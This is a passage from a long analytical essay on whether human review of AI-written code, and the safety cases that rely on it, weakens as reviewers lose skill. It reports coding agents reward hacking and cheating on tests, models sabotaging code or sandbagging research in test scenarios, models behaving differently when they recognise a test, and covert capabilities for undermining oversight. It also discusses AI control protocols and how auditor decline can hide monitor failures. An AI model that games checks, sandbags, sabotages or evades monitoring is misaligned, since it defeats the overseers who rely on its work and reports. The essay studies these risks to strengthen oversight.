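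A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is consistent with the Norwegian one. It followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in their unaided detection. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are less sure, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could mask a loss of skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

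For code, this evidence is only suggestive. Looking for a growth on a video image is a different task from working out that a voucher may be worth more than the order. The medical AI only marks possible growths while the doctor still performs the whole examination, whereas a coding agent takes over the writing through which developers used to learn. The colonoscopy results could therefore understate the long-term loss of skill in software. But if a company found that its reviewers were catching a smaller share of faults without AI help after a year with agents, it would face the same question as the Polish researchers, which is whether the reviewers had lost the ability to find the faults or had stopped looking as hard.

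### Is the loss harmless?

People who aren't worried often say that reviewing is itself practice, and there is some evidence for this. In the holiday experiment, how often people reviewed code affected whether they found the vulnerability. Working with AI can also involve a lot of reviewing, and one of Anthropic's engineers estimated that their work had become more than 70 per cent reviewing and revising code. But if Bainbridge was right, practice has to come with feedback. A developer who writes a faulty function often sees it fail within seconds, while a reviewer who approves the voucher fault may hear about it months later or never, and until then will probably think the review was good. At the company that doubled its output, most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment, and if those involved little reading, they gave little practice. Agents also don't necessarily lead people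 to review more of each other's work. In the survey by Mali and colleagues, 18 of the 48 respondents rated reviewing other developers' pull requests lower with AI, and nobody rated it higher.

The engineer who said lost skills could come back may be right about skills he or she once had, and the Norwegian results are mildly encouraging on this point. But a junior developer who never learned to debug has no such skill to recover, and if nobody has read a module, someone must learn it from scratch. A team may also need knowledge sooner than anyone can acquire it. When the PHP maintainers had to choose a repair for their critical flaw, the few developers who understood that part of the language were busy, and nobody else could have learned it in an afternoon.

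In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps might spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, impaired or misleading. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials that could settle whether the effect is real. The reallocation argument is convincing for many coding skills, such as remembering the exact names of functions. It is less reassuring about finding faults, because reviewers need that ability when the AI misleads them.

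Programmers have also given up skills before without disaster. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine and managed its memory by hand. In the higher-level languages that followed, a compiler or interpreter handles these details, and few people today could do that work or need to. Some of Anthropic's staff see English as the next such language. One was glad to have learned the low-level operations but would rather think about what the code is for. Another pointed out that something was lost in the earlier change, because most engineers no longer deeply understand how programs handle memory.

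The comparison works only as far as an agent resembles a compiler. A compiler follows fixed rules, and the program it receives already determines what happens in every case, whether or not the programmer intended it. A shop's request to accept gift vouchers leaves open what should happen when a voucher is worth more than the order. The agent has to decide, and somebody has to notice what it decided. If agents almost always made such decisions the way the shop wanted, the shop could leave their code unread, like a compiler's output, and it would no longer matter whether anyone there could review it.

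## Is code easier to check than other work done by AI?

A team that doesn't read its agents' code needs another way to tell whether the agents make good decisions. Many AI researchers expect checking the agents' work to be an easy way to do this, because judging work usually takes less effort than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Wei adds that engineers need years to write a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works.

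*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of its author's disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate almost anything. But the Instagram example is less reassuring than it looks, because a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site lets strangers read private messages.

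### One failing case is enough

A reviewer can refute the voucher change with a single case. An order of 15 with a voucher of 20 gives a total of minus 5, and the change is wrong however many other tests pass. Whoever writes the change has to get every case right. If prices and vouchers can each be any amount up to 1,000, to two decimal places, there are about ten billion combinations. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI in fields without exact checks, points out that anyone who can check answers could also produce one, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. Producing an answer takes more work than checking one because of that search.

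A reviewer who opens the voucher change, however, doesn't have the failing case yet and must also search for it. Confirming a fault that somebody else has pointed out takes little effort. Finding an unreported one takes more, and showing that none is left means reasoning about all ten billion combinations. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike used bugs to illustrate the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He said that people are not good at finding all the bugs in a codebase, but that if a language model points to a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is one. This is a good argument for giving human reviewers an AI assistant, but it doesn't apply to code on which the assistant makes no comment.

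Some properties of code can't be checked by any general method. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. In practice, a reviewer can avoid this problem by sending back any code whose behaviour isn't clear. Honest authors will then write clearer code, but the reviewer still has to watch for dishonest authors, who will try to make bad code look clear.

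Understanding the code also takes effort. Wei concedes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about research done with AI agents, claims that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, since the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic first. Wei suggests preparing tests with ample coverage so that anyone can check a solution in seconds, but somebody has to think of the right cases beforehand.

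### What the specification leaves out

Suppose the shop learns from the voucher fault and adopts a rule that the amount due must never be negative. An agent submits this:

```python
def amount_due(order):
    return 0
```

The program follows the rule for every order and voucher, but it gives away the shop's stock. Under a better rule, the customer would pay the price minus the voucher, or nothing if the voucher is larger. That rule would exclude the giveaway program and allow a correct one. Neither rule covers the unspent 5, so a program that quietly cancels it passes both. Checking compares the code with a specification, a statement of what the code should do, so it can't reveal that the specification is missing something.

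Writing a complete specification is itself a production task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about lists of acceptable answers written by language models: judging an answer against a list is easy, but writing the list requires recalling everything that belongs on it, and models leave things out without any sign that they have. If an AI system wrote the shop's rules, they could therefore have gaps that someone would still need to find.

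Tests are the most common form of specification, and researchers have measured how much they miss. Much of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with the developers' own fix and tests. For one problem, the developers changed escape(), a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an altered version of their fix that changes how the program behaves but still passes every test. The tests check only the output of escape(), not urlize(), another function that relies on it. The voucher fault has the same structure, with the payment module in place of urlize().

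*SWE-Proof* (2026) searched systematically for such gaps. For each AI-written fix that had passed all the tests, an auditor tried to write a new test that the AI's fix would fail and the developers' fix would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8 per cent of the fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) analysed 100 AI-written fixes that only stronger tests had exposed as faulty, and found that 47 per cent contained wrong logic and 35 per cent handled the main case but not unusual ones.

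Tests can also reject good work. *SWE-ABS* reports that for 53 of the 500 problems, the tests it produced required details specific to the developers' fix. Tests from real pull requests can have the same problem because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains, developers write them to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

Maintainers apply a broader standard than either kind of test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Their reasons could include poor code quality, which no test in the set measures. They also accepted only 68 per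 cent of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR reports the AI scores relative to that figure.

### How little effort can a checker get away with?

Trębacz and colleagues compared how much computing AI needs to check code with how much it needs to write it. They started with problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. They then had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, examine the same code, and varied how much computing it could use for thinking. The reviewer caught a large share of the known serious faults even with a small fraction of the computing that the coding agent had used to write a change. Extra computing mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

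But as the budget shrank, the catch rate fell faster on the agent's code than on human-written code. Checking on a small budget therefore works worse on agent-written code, which now makes up most of the code that needs checking.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the experiment, which is that its test set contains only faults that people had already identified. If the reviewer used a larger budget to find something new, a person would have to investigate the finding before it could be scored. The test set also started from an AI reviewer's comments, so it would include a fault like the one in the voucher change only if that earlier reviewer had noticed it. The result shows that an AI reviewer can find a certain kind of fault again at low cost. The cost of finding faults that nobody has found yet, which an overseer would most like to know, is still unknown.

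Some evidence that work is easier to check than to produce comes from outside code. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own work step by step. Human annotators decided which steps were correct. All three models judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. A model that approved every step without reading it would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the models did better than blind approval. That doesn't show by itself that they could be trusted to catch errors.

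### Why code is a favourable case

People can run a program, which they can't do with most other work. They can try it on a thousand inputs overnight, compare its behaviour before and after a change, and release it to one customer in a hundred first. If it fails, they can usually restore the previous version within minutes, although this doesn't recover losses such as cash that customers have already withdrawn. Faults also leave records, so researchers can later count what reviewers missed.

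Other work that people may want to hand to AI lacks most of these advantages:

| Work | Quickest useful check | When a mistake is likely to show | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a program | Run it and its tests | In seconds, or months later if the case is rare | Usually the code, not always the damage |
| Research judgement, such as which experiment to run | An expert's opinion | When the experiment fails, or when others can't repeat it | Mostly, but the time is gone |
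| Long-term strategy | Experts' opinions and past cases | After years, with many other possible causes | Often not |
| The design of a new AI system | Trial runs and benchmarks | Perhaps only after release, in a situation nobody tried | Before release, yes; afterwards, only while its developers control every copy |

The kinds of work done by AI overlap. An agent that designs an AI system also writes code, and tests can show that the training program runs without errors but not that the model it produces will be honest. A research project contains many small tasks with definite answers, such as checking whether a table adds up.

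*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, distinguishes tasks that have what it calls a bounded check from those that don't. When a task has one, checking the work is easier than producing it. Unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments have none, so the person checking them needs roughly the competence to do the work. Those are also the tasks for which AI help is most tempting. In a scientific example from Wei, anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

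An overseer without an exact check can still be useful. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that choosing among outputs by an approximate judgement of quality improves them on average, though it can't guarantee that any one is correct. A better average may be enough for a hundred summaries of research papers, but it gives little assurance about a single decision to release a powerful AI system.

### Machine-checked proof

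The strongest form of checking is a formal proof, which covers every case at once. Someone states the claim in a formal language, for example that for every order and every voucher the amount due is at least zero, and then proves it in very small steps. A short program called a kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts them all, the claim holds for the ten billion combinations and for every larger amount too. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that "a proof checker cannot be flattered", and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasively.

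Engineers have used formal proofs to check software where mistakes have serious consequences. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems as examples, and notes that even experts find the proofs slow to write. Its author found Claude Code surprisingly good at writing them, but still had to act as the agent's "project manager".

AI has since made writing code much faster. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and that two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to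 repair. His published proof runs to 129 pages. The Claude agents' version, written in a language called Lean, contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. At the 125 lines an hour that Fagan gave for preparing an inspection, one person would need about fifty years of full-time work to read it.

Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true, but people do have to check which statement Lean verified. It has to be Fermat's Last Theorem, not an easier statement that resembles it. Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matches the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The proof also has to rest on acceptable assumptions, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms and no placeholders for missing steps. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who had been leading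 a multi-year community effort to formalize the theorem, agreed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

A false proof of the same theorem shows why the assumptions matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines that Lean marked as correct. The security company had found that Lean's definition of a text-handling function and the compiled version of that function could give different answers. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the false proof relied on an extra axiom that tells Lean to trust compiled code. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Anthropic's proof doesn't use that axiom.

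Fermat's theorem suits this method unusually well because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed for centuries about what it means. The shop has no such statement for its payment module. To write one, it would have to say what counts as a refund, what happens to an unspent voucher and who pays the tax on it, and the managers may never have discussed half of this. Formal specifications close the gap between tests and intended behaviour when the intention is clear. In *SWE-Proof*, agents wrote their own specifications before fixing a bug. Once the auditor's extra tests were added, their average pass rate fell by 27 percentage points with specifications in structured English, but by only 0.1 points with formal ones. However, the study treated the developers' fix as the right answer, so it couldn't detect cases in which the developers themselves wanted the wrong thing.

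A formal proof about code doesn't make anyone understand the code. Anthropic says formal proofs should not replace explanations that people can follow. For example, a proof that a shop's payment module never overpays would not explain to next year's developers why the module treats negative charges as refunds.

Formal verification is less useful for the AI systems themselves. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls verification an important part of a portfolio of approaches, but argues that conventional software, which is the easiest kind to prove things about, won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Developers will therefore keep using trained models for those tasks and will need other ways to deal with the risks. No one has a one-line formal statement of what it would mean for such a model to be safe, either.

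### When the faults are not honest mistakes

A coding agent may try to pass the check rather than do the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The measure covers 20 models and averages the share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios. At the low end, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gives the high end, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

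Small differences between models mean little here. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each variant ran five times. Claude Opus 5.5 had a measured rate of 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too wide for chance to explain.

It is easy to calculate how cheating changes what a passing test means. Suppose an agent's honest work passes the tests in 70 per cent of runs, 90 per cent of the honest work that passes is right, and every cheating run passes but leaves the job undone. All the figures except the two cheating rates are invented.

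| Out of 100 runs | Agent that cheats in 0.8% | Agent that cheats in 62.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work that passes and is right | 62.5 | 23.4 |
| Honest work that passes but is wrong | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Cheating that passes | 0.8 | 62.8 |
| All runs that pass | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Share of passing work that is right | 89% | 26% |

The agent that cheats more also passes more tests, so a manager who compared the two by pass rate would choose the one whose passing work is usually worthless. These numbers won't carry over to real pull requests, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of ordinary programming and its definition of cheating includes overstepping limits as well as fooling the scoring. How developers describe the task probably matters too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after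 learning that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, which is roughly the rule many software teams use.

Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and describes the results as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases.

When mistakes are honest, each additional test helps, because the author didn't choose where the mistakes would fall. When an agent is working to pass the tests, its faults tend to collect in whatever the tests don't cover, and fifty more tests of the same kind may add almost nothing. Its explanations and comments become weaker evidence for the same reason. Rollback also becomes less reliable, since it depends on somebody noticing the fault in time.

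Some agents may deliberately sabotage code, as frontier models did in test scenarios described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Of the aids discussed here, machine-checked proof is the most reliable against a dishonest author, because the proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whatever the author intends. The remaining weak points are the specification and the assumptions, which people have to read closely but which are usually much shorter than the code.

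### Two inferences from code

If people fail to oversee AI-written code, we can reasonably expect them to fail at overseeing harder work. A reviewer's job shouldn't get easier when they can't run the work, test it or undo it. The AI reviewers' results support this, since they did far worse on instruction files, where tests could settle much less, than on confirmed bugs.

The strength of this inference depends on why reviewers fail, though. Developers may skim a change because they know they can roll it back tomorrow and because 200 more are waiting. A board that makes three irreversible strategic decisions a year may spend weeks on each, so silent approvals at a busy software company predict little about that board. The holiday-code experiment is better evidence, because many participants still missed the vulnerability after learning that there was one. When people miss a problem despite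 looking for it and having enough time, that kind of failure should carry over to work that is harder to check.

The opposite inference, from success on code to success elsewhere, is much weaker. Reviewers might do well on code because tests do much of the checking for them. AI reviewers have a further advantage that may not carry over to other work. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI reviewers will improve fastest at finding faults that a test can confirm, and more slowly at spotting bad research plans. Success with honest authors also doesn't show how the same reviewers would do against an agent that games the checks.

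Success is also harder to recognise in other kinds of work than in code. If an overseer approves a bad ten-year strategy, the record may look the same for years as it would for a good one.

The second inference is sound when the other work has the same aids, as mathematics does when people can state the theorem formally. For work without them, the most useful evidence from code would come from reviewers who also lacked them. Researchers could hide the test results, forbid running the program and ask reviewers whether the shop should have built the voucher feature that way at all. Reviewers who did well under those conditions would be showing judgement that might also help them review a research plan.

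## What happens to safety plans if their human auditors get worse?

AI companies already rely on people's judgement of AI output when they argue that their models are safe to use. These people are human auditors, and they may do either of two jobs. Some stop bad output directly, like an engineer who refuses to approve the voucher change. Others measure how well an automated check works, like a researcher who reads a sample of an AI reviewer's verdicts to find out how often they are right. If auditors get worse at either job, the safety plan gets weaker, but how much weaker depends on how much the plan relies on them.

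### What Anthropic's risk reports ask of people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system's risk is acceptably low under stated conditions. Anthropic has published several documents of this kind, beginning with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). Anthropic's fuller *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers, among other dangers, the possibility that a model that writes much of an organisation's critical code could use that access to plant security holes or distort safety research.

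Two hypothetical situations in the report show why human review matters. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. It would consider such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and how well the company monitored them. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company has moved a long way from the first situation.

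Even so, the February argument does not rest mainly on people reading code. It makes four main claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The first three are that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous, lasting goals, that tests found no such goals in this model, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The fourth is that the model is too weak at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm while safeguards are in place. One of those safeguards is human review, which was required before code joined Anthropic's shared codebases. The company also listed security controls, automated checks and reports from staff, and said that no single measure gave very strong assurance.

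Anthropic then rated how much each consideration reduces the risk along eight routes to catastrophe. It rated the model's lack of harmful inclinations as a strong reason for reassurance on three routes and a moderate one on five. It rated monitoring and related safeguards, which include code review, as a moderate reason on five routes and a weak one on three. One route is a model planting security holes that later models could exploit. Anthropic argued that catching a fairly low percentage of these attempts would probably be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because a few clear discoveries could lead the company to withdraw or modify the model.

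The report describes human review of pull requests but gives no figure for the share of problems reviewers catch. Elsewhere, Anthropic admits that employees approve an agent's routine commands with little caution, probably because nearly all the commands they see are harmless.

People play a different part in guarding against sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poor work. A model could sandbag safety research through many small failures that look like ordinary incompetence. Anthropic argued that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard, partly because people still took part in every critical stage of the research and reviewed it. The company rated this human involvement as a weak reason and expected it to become weaker as AI agents took over more of the research. This part of its safety case would therefore weaken even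 if nobody lost any skill.

Human judgement matters more in parts of the argument that don't involve reading code. Claude models run and score many of the tests for dangerous goals, and Anthropic says its trust in these AI evaluators comes mainly from dozens of hours people spent reading their output. Anthropic also relied on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace its researchers, because most of the automated tests of this ability had become too easy for the model. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

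| What Anthropic argued in February | What people contributed | Weight of their contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Someone would notice sabotaged code | Reviewed code before it joined shared codebases | One of several safeguards, which together rated "moderate" at best |
| Models couldn't do much damage by sandbagging | Took part in safety research and reviewed it | "Weak", and likely to weaken further |
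| The model had no dangerous goals | Read the output of AI evaluators | Main basis for trusting those evaluators |
| The model couldn't replace AI researchers | Answered a survey about its abilities | Main basis for the conclusion |

Outside reviewers had more doubts about the last two rows than about code review. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the sabotage argument and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed most about the tests for dangerous goals, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without major incidents. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the framing was poor and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.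 METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so the report's argument covers both the model's inclinations and the monitoring and security around it. Monitoring and security are needed because the assessment of inclinations can be wrong. In one exercise, the tests failed to detect a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave under certain conditions, but monitoring caught it.

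Anthropic counts staff reading the model's work as an important part of monitoring. It says staff "usually review its work" because they don't blindly trust the model and know the mistakes it often makes. As models make fewer ordinary mistakes, staff will have less reason to look closely, even if the remaining faults are just as serious.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), examines the report's eight main claims. The first is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.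 The report describes an AI system reviewing pull requests, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code review. Anthropic has not said so, but if thezvi is right, human review had largely disappeared within six months of being mandatory in February.

Human code review is therefore a small part of Anthropic's published argument, and losing it would weaken the argument but not destroy it. Losing people who can tell whether the AI evaluators are right would do more damage, because the claim that the models lack dangerous goals partly depends on those evaluators. Some safety research depends more directly on human auditors. AI control studies how to use models safely even if they are working against their developers. In its experiments, a weaker trusted model checks code for deliberate flaws (trusted monitoring) and humans audit a limited amount of it, so the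 experiments assume that the auditors are competent.

### The argument, premise by premise

The worry that such plans will undermine themselves has four premises:

1. The plan needs people who can recognise bad AI output.
2. That ability needs practice.
3. Using AI removes the practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If all four are true, the plan gets weaker the longer people use AI, even if the AI itself never changes.

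Anthropic's reports support the first premise, but they also suggest that a plan may need only a few such people. Dozens of hours of reading would take one person a few weeks, so a company could let most of its engineers lose the ability to find faults and still keep a small team of good auditors. But a small team has to know a lot. An auditor who doesn't know that the shop's payment module pays out negative charges can't tell whether an AI reviewer was right to pass the voucher change. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge its reviewer's comments found the task very hard when they didn't know the code.

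A plan might also rely less on auditors and more on what happens when people use the model, as METR partly did, but someone still has to notice when things go wrong. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's models broke into real websites three times during tests, and the company found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. A competent person who had read the right record might have seen the problem at once, so the delay wasn't necessarily due to a lack of skill.

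The second premise is plausible, but the evidence from other professions is mixed, so it is uncertain for people who already have the skill. It is more secure for their successors, who never acquired the skill. A plan that has to work for fifteen years will depend on people who are now learning to program with agents.

The third premise is only partly true, because auditors also get practice from reading AI output if they learn which of their verdicts were wrong. They would seldom learn this for rare, serious faults. Suppose an auditor reads 20 changes a day, or about 5,000 a year, and one change in 5,000 contains sabotage. The auditor will see one case a year on average and, if they miss it, may never find out. They will get far more practice at approving harmless changes, which is how Anthropic's staff seem to have become less cautious about routine commands.

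Taken literally, the fourth premise is false, because AI reviewers already catch many of the faults that people miss, and a company could have its auditors practise without AI. A weaker version, that nothing replaces the lost practice unless somebody arranges a replacement, is more convincing. Even if that version is true, a company couldn't judge from it how much to worry, because its plan may tolerate worse auditors if its AI reviewers are good enough.

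### More code or less skill?

A simple calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose an AI reviewer examines every pull request and people read some of them as well. If people are as good at finding the faults that the AI misses as they are at finding any others, then:

**missed faults = faults × (1 − AI catch rate) × (1 − share read by people × human catch rate)**

If there are 10 faults and an AI reviewer catches 70 per cent of them, 3 remain. People read 90 per cent of the pull requests and catch half the faults in what they read, so they remove 45 per cent of those 3. On average, 1.65 faults get through.

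Now suppose that coding agents triple the amount of code, the number of faults rises to 30, and people read only 68 per cent of the pull requests. (This reading rate and the earlier one roughly match those at the company that set out to double its output, if every silent approval counts as reading.) The number of missed faults rises to 5.94. If the human catch rate also falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the number of missed faults reaches 7.16.

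In this example, the growth in volume adds 4.29 missed faults, while the loss of skill adds 1.22. Volume still has the larger effect if skill falls first. Missed faults then rise from 1.65 to 2.19, and the extra code adds almost 5 more.

But when the volume of code grows, more faults get through mostly because there are more of them, not because reviewers read a smaller share of the code. If reviewers still read 90 per cent of the larger volume, 4.95 faults would get through instead of 5.94. A company that doesn't intend to write less code therefore has about as much to gain from protecting its reviewers' skill as from getting them to read more.

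It could also improve its AI reviewer. The AI would have to catch about 93 per cent of faults, up from 70, to bring missed faults back to 1.65 with the weaker human reviewers. Once it did, restoring the human catch rate to 50 per cent would prevent only about 0.3 more misses. With a good enough AI reviewer, even a large loss of human skill lets few extra ordinary faults through.

These results are based on the assumption that human and AI misses are unrelated, which is probably too optimistic. Of every 100 bugs in the public part of CRBugBench, the best AI reviewer missed about 10 that people had caught before merging and 18 that they hadn't. People had therefore caught about 36 per cent of the bugs that the AI missed, compared with half of all the bugs in the test.

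In the next table, humans catch 36 per cent of the faults that the AI misses, instead of 50 per cent. When their skill declines, this rate falls in the same proportion, to about 22 per cent.

| Situation | Missed faults if misses are unrelated | Missed faults if they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faults, people read 90% | 1.65 | 2.03 |
| 30 faults, people read 68% | 5.94 | 6.80 |
| The same, after human skill falls | 7.16 | 7.68 |
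| 30 faults, people read nothing | 9.00 | 9.00 |

When reviewers' misses overlap with the AI's, more faults get through in each of the first three rows, but the loss of skill lets through 0.88 more faults instead of 1.22. Reviewers who mostly find faults the AI has already caught add less, so their decline matters less. If they found only faults that the AI also caught, 9 would get through however skilled they were.

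Suppose instead that people notice 80 per cent of the faults that the AI misses, perhaps because those faults depend on what the shop wants. If that rate falls to 48 per cent, the number of missed faults rises from 4.10 to 6.06. Lost skill does the most harm where people notice faults that AI misses, so a company that measures only its auditors' overall catch rate could misjudge how much it needs them.

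The calculation also treats all faults as equally bad, which doesn't suit deliberate sabotage. Anthropic argues that catching a few of several attempts may be enough, because each discovery prompts a search for the rest. Suppose AI reviewers have missed five sabotaged changes. If people read 68 per cent of changes and catch half the faults in them, they have about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five. If they catch only 30 per cent of the faults in the changes they read, the chance is still 68 per cent, so even weakened auditors are useful by this measure.

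That result assumes that auditors have an independent chance of catching each attempt. If they have lost the ability to recognise a certain kind of fault, they may miss all five attempts for the same reason. A catch rate of 30 per cent could mean that auditors catch every kind of fault 30 per cent of the time, or that they always catch some kinds and never catch others. Anthropic's argument is much stronger in the first case.

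### When auditors are the yardstick

All these calculations treat the AI reviewer's catch rate as known. In practice, somebody has to measure it, and weaker auditors can get it wrong without realising.

Suppose a company's code contains 100 faults and an AI reviewer catches 65 of them. Its true catch rate is 65 per cent, but the company can't measure this because nobody has a complete list of the faults. Instead, the company asks experienced people to study the code, and they can recognise 60 of the faults. The AI caught 54 of those 60, so the company scores it at 90 per cent. Some years later, the company repeats the test on equally difficult code with people who can recognise only 40 of the 100 faults. The AI catches 38 of those 40 and scores 95 per cent.

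| | Skilled auditors | Less skilled auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the code | 100 | 100 |
| Faults the AI reviewer catches | 65 | 65 |
| Faults the auditors can recognise | 60 | 40 |
| Recognised faults that the AI also catches | 54 | 38 |
| The AI reviewer's score | 90% | 95% |
| Misses the auditors can see | 6 | 2 |

The AI reviewer still misses 35 faults, but the auditors now find only 2 of those misses instead of 6. Its developers therefore have fewer examples to learn from and less reason to think it needs improving.

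Worse auditors don't always make an AI reviewer look better. If the AI had caught all 20 of the faults the auditors stopped recognising, its score would have fallen to 85 per cent. The score rises in this example because the auditors stop recognising a larger share of the faults the AI misses than of those it catches. This could easily happen in practice, because people who start from an AI review tend to look mainly where it has commented. Auditors who work this way for years will get plenty of experience with the kinds of fault the AI reports and little with the kinds it misses.

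One possible warning sign is a fall in the share of the AI reviewer's findings that people confirm. The reviewer reports 65 real faults in each test, but the auditors can confirm 54 of them in the first and only 38 in the second. Even if the AI raises no false alarms, the share confirmed falls from 83 to 58 per cent. A careful company would ask whether its auditors had got worse, but a less careful one would decide that the reviewer was raising too many false alarms and train it to report less, which could teach it to ignore real faults.

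Combining the two calculations shows the larger danger. If the company put the measured scores into the earlier formula for 30 faults, with people reading 68 per cent of pull requests and missing faults independently of the AI, it would expect 1.98 missed faults while its reviewers were skilled and 1.19 after their skill had declined. With the AI's true catch rate of 65 per cent, the numbers are 6.93 and 8.36. The company would think its safety had improved when it had got worse, and by the end seven times as many faults would get through as it expected. It might then cut human review further because the AI reviewer seemed to be doing well.

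The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's safety case includes a similar step. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading records from the company's most important automated tests and monitoring during training, and a substantial minority of their sample did not depend on the AI's own scores. They found few important misses, which is good evidence only to the extent that they would have recognised a miss. Fewer hours of reading would make the estimate less precise, but less skilled readers could bias it, and having them read more wouldn't remove the bias.

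### When poorer judgement trains the next model

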